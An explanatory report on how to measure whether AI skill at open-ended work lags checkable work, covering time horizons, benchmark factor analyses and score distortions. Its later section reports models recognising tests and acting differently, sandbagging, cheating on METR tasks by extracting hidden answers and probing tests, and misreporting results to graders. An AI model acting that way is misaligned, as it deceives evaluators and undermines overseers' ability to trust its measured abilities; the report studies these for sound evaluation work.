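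The expenditure horizon mainly measures how well an agent decides which experiments to run, how long to pursue an idea and when to stop. It also depends on the agent's engineering and its supply of ideas, so a short horizon doesn't show which of these is lacking. The difference between the gains an agent claims and the gains that survive a rerun separately measures how well it interprets noisy results. Neither measures how well it chooses a question, because the contest sets the goal and success is judged by timing. The speedrun is a checkable task, so its results should count as checkable skill in any comparison with open-ended skill.

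Grading the ideas in a speedrun would capture more research judgment than timing alone. In an April note, METR (2026) classified 77 speedrun records by how non-obvious their ideas were. It gave the highest grade to widely adopted research contributions, such as the Muon optimizer, a training method that developers later used for the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. An agent that saved one second with such an idea would show more research judgment than one that saved two seconds by adjusting settings.

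These horizons also no longer cover the best models. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. METR may have underestimated the models it did test, because experiments made up about 70–90% of their costs and its setup encouraged heavy use of GPUs. But the horizons would be too long if developers trained their models on the speedrun, which they may have done. METR found signs of such contamination in runs that started from an older record.

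### What developers report about their own research

Developers are best placed to know how much research their models do, but they also have an interest in how the answer sounds. Anthropic's June 2026 post on AI that builds itself cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions, as graded by a language model. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company treats this as evidence of self-improvement. The sessions have the advantage of being real work, which few benchmarks measure. But success in a session shows that Claude did what a researcher asked, and the researcher may have made the important decisions before the session began.

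Such a series also depends on what staff ask for. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of routine requests and 20% of hard ones, and 80% of requests are routine, so its overall success rate is 76%. A better model succeeds at 95% and 30%, so staff trust it with more hard work, and half of the requests are now hard. The overall rate falls to 62.5%, although the model has improved at both kinds of work. The rate can also rise without any improvement in the model if staff learn to avoid requests that it handles badly. Giving each new model the same sample of old requests would remove this effect, as long as the answers hadn't entered its training data.

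Output is easier to measure than judgment. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Even if he is right, faster coding could raise productivity without any improvement in the model's judgment about what to try.

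Anthropic has also surveyed its researchers. According to METR, staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and 4 of 18 thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. METR's own survey found a self-reported gain of about two times. Both reports advise caution, and people can misjudge such effects, as they did in METR's early-2025 trial, where AI made experienced developers slower.

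OpenAI's evidence includes a single case from the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, when the company said the model had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety document for GPT-5.6 doesn't mention this. The claim is evidence that the model is useful in real research, but without a record of who chose the experiments and interpreted them, outsiders can't tell how much of the judgment came from the model.

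### Taste in day-to-day automation

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes the same limits as a user. In spring 2026, he tried to automate small AI safety projects with software he had written to coordinate several agents. His biggest obstacle was the models' poor taste. They made bad choices or rated something as good when it wasn't. He could still get them to complete parts of straightforward projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He often compensated for their poor choices by having them work far more thoroughly, even though much of the extra work had little value.

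Greenblatt also asked his system to improve some AI software that was already well optimised. He estimates that it made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to slightly more than a week. Its progress was limited by how well it could find good ideas, choose which to investigate and divide its effort between them, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. METR's speedrun agents behaved in much the same way. Greenblatt found Claude Opus 4.5 too reluctant to use resources and Opus 4.6 too willing, much as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol erred in opposite directions in the shadow evaluations.

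Greenblatt suggests that taste is improving more slowly than general agentic ability because it carries over poorly between fields and comes either from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field. In fields where developers can't easily reward good judgment, improvement depends mostly on pretraining, which he guesses is advancing two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

This is one practitioner's observation, made with his own tools on projects he chose. He acknowledges that some of what looked like stupidity may have been a side effect of badly designed training rewards. Kirgis and colleagues and METR found similar problems, but neither measured how fast taste is improving. To measure that rate, an evaluator could save decision points from finished projects, along with everything the researchers knew at the time, and ask successive models what to do next. Experts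 could grade the choices without knowing which model made them. Giving the same models software tasks of similar length, graded by tests, would show how much they had improved at checkable work.

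## Whether open-ended skill appears as a separate factor in the data

Greenblatt's view that taste is improving more slowly than general agentic ability assumes that the two are at least partly separate. If one ability determined both, evaluators could measure it with cheap, checkable tests and use the results to predict performance on open-ended work. If there are two abilities, some models should do better on several open-ended tests than their checkable scores predict.

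### Fitting one score to many benchmarks

Looking for a second ability starts with a good measure of the first. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calculate a single capability score for each model from whichever benchmarks it has taken. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If D_b and α_b are both 2, a model with a capability of 2.5 should score 73%, and one with a capability of 3 should score 88%.

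Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. If A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, B's results link the two. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the values that minimized the squared error plus a small penalty for extreme values.

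Epoch AI uses this method to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. Epoch leaves out benchmarks that produce Elo-style ratings, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The index therefore excludes some tests based on people's preferences, a common way to grade open-ended work.

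One number per model predicts benchmark scores well. In the original paper, it explained 81% of the variation in scores, on average, across benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. But Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks probably lean toward fields such as maths and reasoning, so their "general" score may mostly measure checkable skill.

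A good fit also doesn't rule out a large gap between checkable and open-ended skill. If every model did badly at negotiation, the formula would give negotiation tests a high difficulty and still predict the scores accurately. A single factor would mean only that models that are better at one kind of work are also better at the other.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

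Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released in the same year, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points within each year. If the average score on both skills rises by 10 points a year, the variance between years over four years is 125, compared with 25 within each year. Pooling all the models would still give a correlation of 125/(125 + 25) = 0.83. Epoch gives a similar warning about its own figures.

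Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons for the remaining agreement. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But training on checkable tasks would also improve negotiation and research judgment in a deep world, while in a contingent world these would improve only if developers worked on them directly.

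The post looks for evidence using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the best combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component had positive weights on all the post's main benchmarks and captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant compared with random data. Models scored higher on it if they were good at using computers and completing office tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, hence the name "Claudiness". The post takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on agentic coding, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at maths.

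Some evidence also suggests broader transfer. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably didn't train them on, and that models rebuild software nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both tasks are checkable, however, and the article says it is less clear how far such gains extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

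### How a second factor would show

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score that the formula predicts. Suppose models A and B both have a capability of 2.5, based only on checkable tests. They then take three open-ended tests, each with an α of 2 and with difficulties of 2, 2.5 and 3:

| Test | Predicted score for both | A's score | B's score | A's residual | B's residual |
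|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 73% | 81% | 66% | +8 | −7 |
| Business planning | 50% | 59% | 42% | +9 | −8 |
| Research design | 27% | 35% | 18% | +8 | −9 |

A does better than predicted on all three open-ended tests and B does worse. This would happen if A had more of some ability that the checkable tests miss. If A had instead scored 8 points above the prediction in negotiation and 9 below it in planning, the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted scores) would point to separate strengths or to luck. Two models are too few to tell, since three unrelated residuals have the same sign a quarter of the time. The evaluator needs to check whether, across many models, a high residual on one open-ended test goes with high residuals on the others.

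The general score should come from checkable tests alone, because including the open-ended tests would pull each model's score toward its open-ended results and make the residuals smaller.

The same idea works with correlations. If two open-ended tests each correlate at 0.75 with the general score, that score alone would produce a correlation of 0.75² = 0.56 between them. If the tests actually correlate at 0.70, the correlation left after removing the general score is

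(0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.31.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about (2.8/artanh r)² + 4 independent models:

| Remaining correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 30 |
| 0.31 | about 80 |
| 0.2 | about 195 |

Noise makes a separate factor harder to detect. If luck accounts for half of the variation in each test's residuals, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will appear as 0.3. The evaluator also needs at least three open-ended tests, because the single correlation between two tests can't show how strongly each depends on the shared ability. With a fourth, the evaluator can check whether one shared ability fits the results.

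Current tests of strategic skill cover far too few models to show whether open-ended skill is a separate factor. CEO-Bench covered 16 models, PieArena 13 and YC-Bench 12, so at most 12 models could have scores on all three. Models from the same family also provide less information than independent models. For example, if 100 models come from 20 families of five, and residuals within a family correlate at 0.6, they provide about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 29 independent models.

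Residuals can be correlated for reasons other than skill. If one LLM judge grades all the open-ended tests and gives higher scores to a certain model's style, that model will score higher than predicted on all of them. Using a different judge for each test would reduce this problem. A model given more compute on the open-ended tests would also appear to be especially good at them.

Some residuals move together even among checkable tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to recalculate a model's capability from one field's benchmarks while keeping the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) used this method and found that most generations of Claude did better in software, and worse in maths, than their general scores predicted. The maths shortfall had shrunk to within one point for Opus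 4.6 and 4.7. Maths and software tests both have verifiers, so checkable skill isn't a single ability.

An open-ended version of the index could use Epoch's method, but it couldn't show whether open-ended skill was improving more slowly, because that method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### What factor analyses have found

Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis but separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. According to the paper, a valid analysis requires more than 100 models. One factor explained 75% of the variation.

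Other analyses find more factors, partly because of choices the researchers make. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors and found that specialised training mattered more than model size for seven of them. It used varimax rotation, which spreads the shared variation across factors to make each easier to interpret. This tends to hide a general factor even when there is one. Earlier studies had found one factor or three, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to sets of tests that weren't diverse enough. An analysis can't find an open-ended factor if it includes almost no open-ended tests.

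Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared older and newer models on four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from just four models, and with random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variation on average. The drop could mean that models have begun to specialise, but Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

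In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed far more data, covering over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard for open models. They compared six factor structures. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, with a 95% rather than 90% chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one. A benchmark's own factor could reflect a distinct skill, but it could also reflect the format of the questions or training aimed at that test. Hardy and colleagues also point out that many of the models are modified or merged versions of a few originals, so the sample is much less informative than its size suggests.

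The closest test of a separate open-ended factor concerns creativity. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of text tasks in six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language and humour. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation between areas. It appeared both in tasks graded by LLM judges and in tasks scored by formulas, so the judges' preferences can't fully explain it.

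The overall creativity score correlated at 0.55 with a reasoning test and 0.62 with a knowledge test. The reasoning test used analogies between strings of letters in shuffled alphabets, so that models couldn't rely on memorised patterns. After the researchers removed the part of each area's score that the reasoning test predicted, the remaining scores in the six areas still agreed closely. The creativity score also helped predict how well a model's ratings of creative work matched people's ratings, even after the researchers accounted for reasoning and knowledge.

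This is good evidence that creative tasks share something the reasoning test doesn't measure, but the shared factor could still be general capability. Letter puzzles are a narrow measure of reasoning, and noise in a test lowers its correlation with everything else. If only half of the variation in puzzle scores reflected real differences in reasoning, the true correlation between reasoning and creativity would be about 0.8. Controlling for a noisy measure of reasoning also leaves some reasoning ability in the residuals. A stronger test would control for a general score, such as the ECI, that is based on dozens of checkable benchmarks.

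Beaty and colleagues also found that, on a smaller set of tasks, telling models to "be creative" raised their scores about four times as much as turning on their reasoning mode. Those scores measured novelty and diversity, which the instruction directly encourages, so the result is little evidence of whether creativity is a separate ability. None of the six areas covers negotiation, deception or long-horizon planning, so a model that writes original metaphors may still be bad at running a simulated company.

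In an August 2026 extension of Epoch's index to four abilities, the one called agentic capability depends heavily on both the Remote Labor Index, where people grade freelance projects, and SWE-Bench Pro, which uses tests to grade code. Tasks may therefore divide more by whether they require long, multi-step work than by whether a program can check the result. The evidence is weak because only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated fits gave different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for example that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones.

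### Which of METR's tasks are unusually hard for AI

Evaluators can also calculate residuals for tasks, to find out what makes some of them harder for AI than their length suggests. The 2026 analysis in which GPT-5.4 graded METR's tasks took this approach. It covered METR's longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and worked as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 explored each task with the same tools an agent would have and rated it on about 25 features, nearly all of them yes-or-no. These included whether the agent could cheaply check its score, whether the task resembled common training material, and whether it needed new ideas.
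2. For each model, the time-horizon curve gave an expected success rate based on how long the task takes a skilled person.
3. The author compared this with the actual success rate and averaged the differences over four models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex).
4. Three statistics measured whether each feature predicted these differences.

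For example, if the curve predicts a 60% success rate on a two-hour task and the models average 30%, the task is 30 percentage points harder for AI than its length suggests. If most such tasks needed new ideas, that would help explain the gap.

The author named three features in advance as the most promising. One was a version of Greenblatt's category of tasks that take few resources to check and need no new ideas, but not limited to software. The effects of all three were small and uncertain, and one was the opposite of what was expected. Only one feature in the wider set had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant and appeared on only one of the three statistics. That feature was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew.

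The author still believes that AI is much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and gives several reasons why the analysis may have missed this. The main reason is that METR's tasks are all automatically gradable and come from a few technical fields. As a rough illustration, suppose tasks vary evenly from 0 to 10 in how easy they are to check, each point adds 4 percentage points to AI's success rate, and other factors add variation with a standard deviation of 25 points. Across the full range, the correlation between ease of checking and success is 0.42, which about 42 tasks would be enough to detect. Among tasks rated 8 to 10, the correlation falls to 0.09, and detecting it would take about 920 tasks.

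The measurements may also have been too crude. The author checked only some of GPT-5.4's ratings, and a yes-or-no answer loses information about features that vary by degree. Models that cheated scored zero even on tasks they might have solved honestly. The human times are imprecise, and an error in a task's time makes the task look unusually easy or hard for AI. Several related features could also matter together, which would make each one's effect hard to detect.

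This analysis can't show whether models differ in open-ended skill, because it averages the four models' results. A feature could make tasks harder for all of them by the same amount without any model being especially good at handling it. Testing for a separate ability would require analyzing each model's results separately and including many more models.

### Whether human time captures difficulty

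The LessWrong proposal to record the combined cost of human and AI labour comes from a broader argument about what makes tasks hard. A measure of difficulty is "sufficient" if knowing it leaves nothing systematic to explain:

true difficulty = f(human completion time) + ε,

where ε is random error. If human time were sufficient, it wouldn't matter which two-hour tasks an evaluator chose. A clearly specified task and a vague one would be equally hard for a model.

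Some plausible measures clearly fail this test. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance software jobs with the prices that clients paid, and price was only weakly related to how hard the jobs were for AI. Human time does better, but testing whether it is sufficient requires looking for other features that predict the residuals. The analysis of METR's tasks did this and found almost none, but this is only weak support for human time because METR's set leaves out vague tasks.

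The proposed alternative is a portfolio of attributes for each task:

- how long it takes a person, with and without AI
- the cost of the labour, both for people alone and for people and AI combined
- how long a similar task takes from start to finish in the real world
- what someone would pay for the result
- how much information a person had to give the AI when they did the task together

Evaluators could then test which attributes predict success and look at the tasks where the predictions were least accurate. Any feature those tasks shared would be a good candidate for the next attribute to record.

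Combined cost is the proposal's preferred single measure, partly because it accounts for skill. Suppose one task takes an expert four hours at $150 an hour plus $40 of AI use, and another takes a junior employee ten hours at $50 an hour plus $100 of AI use. The second task takes two and a half times as long but costs slightly less, $600 compared with $640. Cost can also cover work that several people share, where it isn't obvious whose time to count.

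A portfolio is harder to interpret than a time horizon. Most people have some idea of how much of their work takes two hours, but not of how much of it matches a particular combination of eight attributes. Predictions that use many attributes are also more likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Most of the proposed attributes measure time or money, and none directly measures how hard the result is to check. An evaluator of open-ended skill would need to add such a measure, such as how often two experts disagree about whether an attempt succeeded and how long they take to decide.

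## What makes a score misleading: test recognition, cheating and training on the test

Even a well-chosen set of tasks gives a misleading score if the model recognises the test, cheats on it or has trained on very similar tasks. These faults change the measured gap between checkable and open-ended scores when they affect the two scores by different amounts. Suppose a model's true scores are 70 on checkable tasks and 40 on open-ended ones, a gap of 30 points. If cheating adds 10 points to the checkable score and 2 to the open-ended one, the measured gap is 38. If instead training on a business simulator adds 15 points to the open-ended score alone, the measured gap is 15.

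### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a note METR published in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI investigator agents explore 36 capability evaluations and 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that an environment looks fake or that a task is a honeypot, a staged temptation to misbehave. Such a model could work hard on capability tests and behave carefully on alignment tests, so neither result would show how it acts in ordinary use.

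Making tests more realistic helps only for a while, because newer models may recognize tests that older ones did not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. OpenAI has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed, but another language model has to simulate the tools' responses, and its mistakes can reveal that the conversation is a test.

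Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real uses of Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–24% of the real ones, but all six respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test.

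The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. A model that expects planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one. The real cases matched the test only approximately, but models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

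A more direct experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot that tempts models to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from adding one sentence to the prompt in one environment.

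Other evidence suggests that awareness of a test sometimes makes little difference. In *Trilemma* (2026), a simulation where each AI agent works for a different employee, agents that suspected a test were no more or less likely to deceive. Only 41 of the 140 agents suspected a test, so the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more. Anthropic found that awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

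Evaluators can't easily correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested, because they lack a single good measure of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures across 37 open models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs of measures. For example, how accurately a model identified tests when asked did not correlate significantly with signs of recognition in its internal activations.

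The effect of test recognition on the gap between checkable and strategic scores depends on what the model infers the evaluator wants. Ordinary maths and coding tests give it little reason to hold back. A negotiation or business simulation can look like a test of honesty, and a model that bargains more gently in response will score lower, which makes the gap look larger. If the model infers that the customers and suppliers aren't real, it may deceive them more freely and earn more, which makes the gap look smaller.

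### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that a model could do this on tests of dangerous abilities, either on people's instructions or by its own choice. One possible motive is to improve its chances of deployment or to face less monitoring.

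The evidence that models can deliberately underperform is stronger than the evidence that they do so unprompted. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a summary of research from December 2025, reports that frontier models recognise evaluations and can adjust their performance to resemble that of weaker systems. METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 and concluded, partly from an AI review of the model's reasoning, that strategic underperformance was unlikely. That conclusion doesn't cover later models, and such a review works only if the reasoning reveals an intention to underperform.

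Redwood Research suggests measuring how well models can evade detection, to decide how far to trust alignment assessments. Models could underperform on those tests too, so a low score would be less reassuring than it looks.

The abilities a model has most reason to hide include strategic ones, such as stealth and deception. If it deliberately underperformed on tests of these, the gap between its checkable and strategic scores would look larger. But developers also worry about hacking, which a program can often score, and hiding that skill would lower the checkable score and make the gap look smaller.

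### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

Cheating made one prominent measurement almost unusable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

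The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

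None of the three methods reliably gives the right answer. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks and honestly succeeds in 30, honestly fails in 30 and cheats in 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model had worked honestly on those 40 attempts, its rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%. Discarding them gives the right rate only if the model would have succeeded in half of them, as it did in the other 60. That is unlikely if it cheats mostly when a task is hard. In Sol's case, discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

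Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure is roughly the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because it relies on the trend, Sol's result can't also be used as evidence that the trend continued.

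Undetected cheating raises checkable scores and makes the gap look larger. METR's *Progress Report* found that some apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, whose results matter most for a trend, involved cheating. Strict scoring can make the gap look too small, because counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates a model's checkable skill if it could have solved the task honestly.

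On open-ended tasks, a model can also cheat by misdescribing its work to the grader. In a benchmark that peralice helped to develop, Fable 5.2 appeared to cheat on about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought some of the remaining cases were grader mistakes, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers its solutions used. A reviewer who reads only the model's report will miss this and score the work too high.

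METR believes that prompts and exact task wording also affect how often a model cheats. Two models' cheating rates are therefore comparable only if both models got the same instructions, and a change in wording from one year to the next could look like a change in skill.

### Unequal elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and budget that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* describes a June 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that scores in software, maths, medicine and cybersecurity rose when models had more tokens (the pieces of text they process) and more attempts. A score therefore means little without a stated budget. The blog goes too far when it concludes that a benchmark score is an artifact of the test procedure, because models still differ under the same procedure.

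A larger budget should help most on tasks that are self-checkable in Greenblatt's sense. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. It checks its attempts either with a reliable test or with its own judgment, which might accept 80% of good attempts and 40% of bad ones. If it submits the first attempt that it accepts, or the last one if it accepts none, its success rates are:

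| Way of checking | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable test | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| Own judgment | 20% | 32% | 33% |

Without a test, more attempts soon stop helping, because no matter how many the model makes, a third of those it accepts are good. A larger budget therefore creates a 66-point gap between two kinds of task that the model was equally good at to begin with. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the actual gains would be smaller.

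This gap is real for a company that will use the model with the same tests and budget. But if an evaluator doubles the budget from one year to the next, the larger budget will cause part of the apparent change in the gap. Reporting both kinds of score at several fixed budgets would show how large that part is.

There seems to be no published comparison of how the same increase in budget affects checkable and open-ended work. The research agents in the shadow evaluations still had money left when their papers were rejected, which fits the idea that open-ended work benefits less from a larger budget. But more reasoning improved forecasting scores in all eight of Metaculus's comparisons, even though forecasters can't check their answers in advance. Poor elicitation can also hold back open-ended scores especially. If better prompts help a model negotiate but add nothing to maths scores that are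 already near 100%, testing without those prompts will make the gap between its negotiation and maths scores look larger.

### Training on the test

Once researchers build a simulator or rubric to measure an open-ended skill, a developer can use the score as a training reward. The model may learn habits that are useful elsewhere, such as keeping better records, but it may also learn which advertising channel always pays best in one simulator, how a scripted opponent responds to a low offer, or what style a judge prefers. Both kinds of learning raise the score, so the gap appears to narrow even if the model is no better at running a business or negotiating.

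Training on checkable benchmarks has the opposite effect. It raises checkable scores beyond the model's wider skill, which makes the gap look larger. If developers once trained mostly on maths and code and now also train on simulators, the measured gap could narrow only because their training changed.

It is still unclear how far gains from rubric-based training carry over. The nearest evidence concerns behaviour more than skill. In August 2026, Qi and others at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed, automatically graded tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then cheated on other graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It misbehaved on those too when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader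 clearly visible. Whether a model applies what it learned from graded work can therefore depend on signs that it is being graded. If the same is true of useful habits, such as careful planning, a model might show them in a simulator but not in a real company.

### Private tasks, changed rules and transfer tests

Keeping tasks private stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train on similar tasks. A private task may also stop being private once an evaluator runs it through the developer's own service.

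In tests of negotiation and deception, an evaluator can compare how a model performs against secret and published opponents. An evaluator can make a similar comparison by changing a simulator's rules. In CEO-Bench, for example, they could alter which advertising channels work and choose the final day at random. A model that had learned to run down its customer base before day 500 would then do worse, while one that could plan should be able to adapt.

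A transfer test measures how much of a gain survives as the tasks become less like the training. It needs a comparison model that starts from the same point and receives the same amount of other training, because general improvement would raise every score. Suppose the results are:

| Test | Model trained on the simulator | Comparison model | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 40 → 70 | 40 → 44 | 26 |
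| Same simulator, new rules and opponents | 38 → 54 | 38 → 42 | 12 |
| Different business simulator | 35 → 41 | 35 → 39 | 2 |

The simulator training produced an extra gain of 26 points on the original test. Nearly half of that gain remained under the new rules, but only 8% carried over to a different simulator. An evaluator who saw only the original test results would greatly overestimate how much the model's planning had improved. The percentages are rough, since a point may be harder to gain on one test than on another.

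Outsiders can rarely run this experiment because they don't control the training, but they can give finished models new kinds of work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that rely on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that strong coding skill doesn't guarantee good judgment, but measuring how much training on code had helped would require the same models' scores without that training.

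Records of real work provide another check on benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Even the lowest estimate of Sol's horizon on METR's tasks, 11.3 hours, would suggest a higher success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. The comparison is loose because OpenAI and METR used different tasks, and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times.

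The difficulty of checking work doesn't fully explain the shortfall either. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks on monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks on writing code to run and serve models, even though tests can check much of that code.

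## Calculating whether the gap is widening or narrowing

The gap is the difference between checkable and open-ended skill on a given date, measured on a common scale. Two people can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the gap is widening, because the answer can depend on the scale they choose.

Suppose last year's best model scored 90% on a set of checkable tasks and 40% on a set of open-ended ones, and this year's best model scores 97% and 60%. In percentage points, the gap has narrowed from 50 to 37. Log-odds give the opposite answer. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

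Last year: ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 2.197 + 0.405 = 2.60

This year: ln(0.97/0.03) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 3.476 − 0.405 = 3.07

The gap has widened in log-odds, although it has narrowed in percentage points. Out of 100 tasks of each kind, open-ended failures fell from 60 to 40, while checkable failures fell from 10 to 3. This eliminated only a third of the open-ended failures but 70% of the checkable ones.

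### Possible common scales

Other scales also disagree about this example:

| Scale | Gap last year | Gap this year | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 50 | 37 | Narrower |
| Log-odds | 2.60 | 3.07 | Wider |
| Nines of reliability | 0.78 | 1.12 | Wider |
| Ratio of time horizons | 20 | 35 | Wider |
| Ratio of costs per success | 47 | 34 | Narrower |
| Human percentile | 82 | 46 | Narrower |

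In a July survey of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) describes nines of reliability, which count how many times the failure rate has fallen by a factor of ten. A success rate of 90% is one nine and 99% is two.

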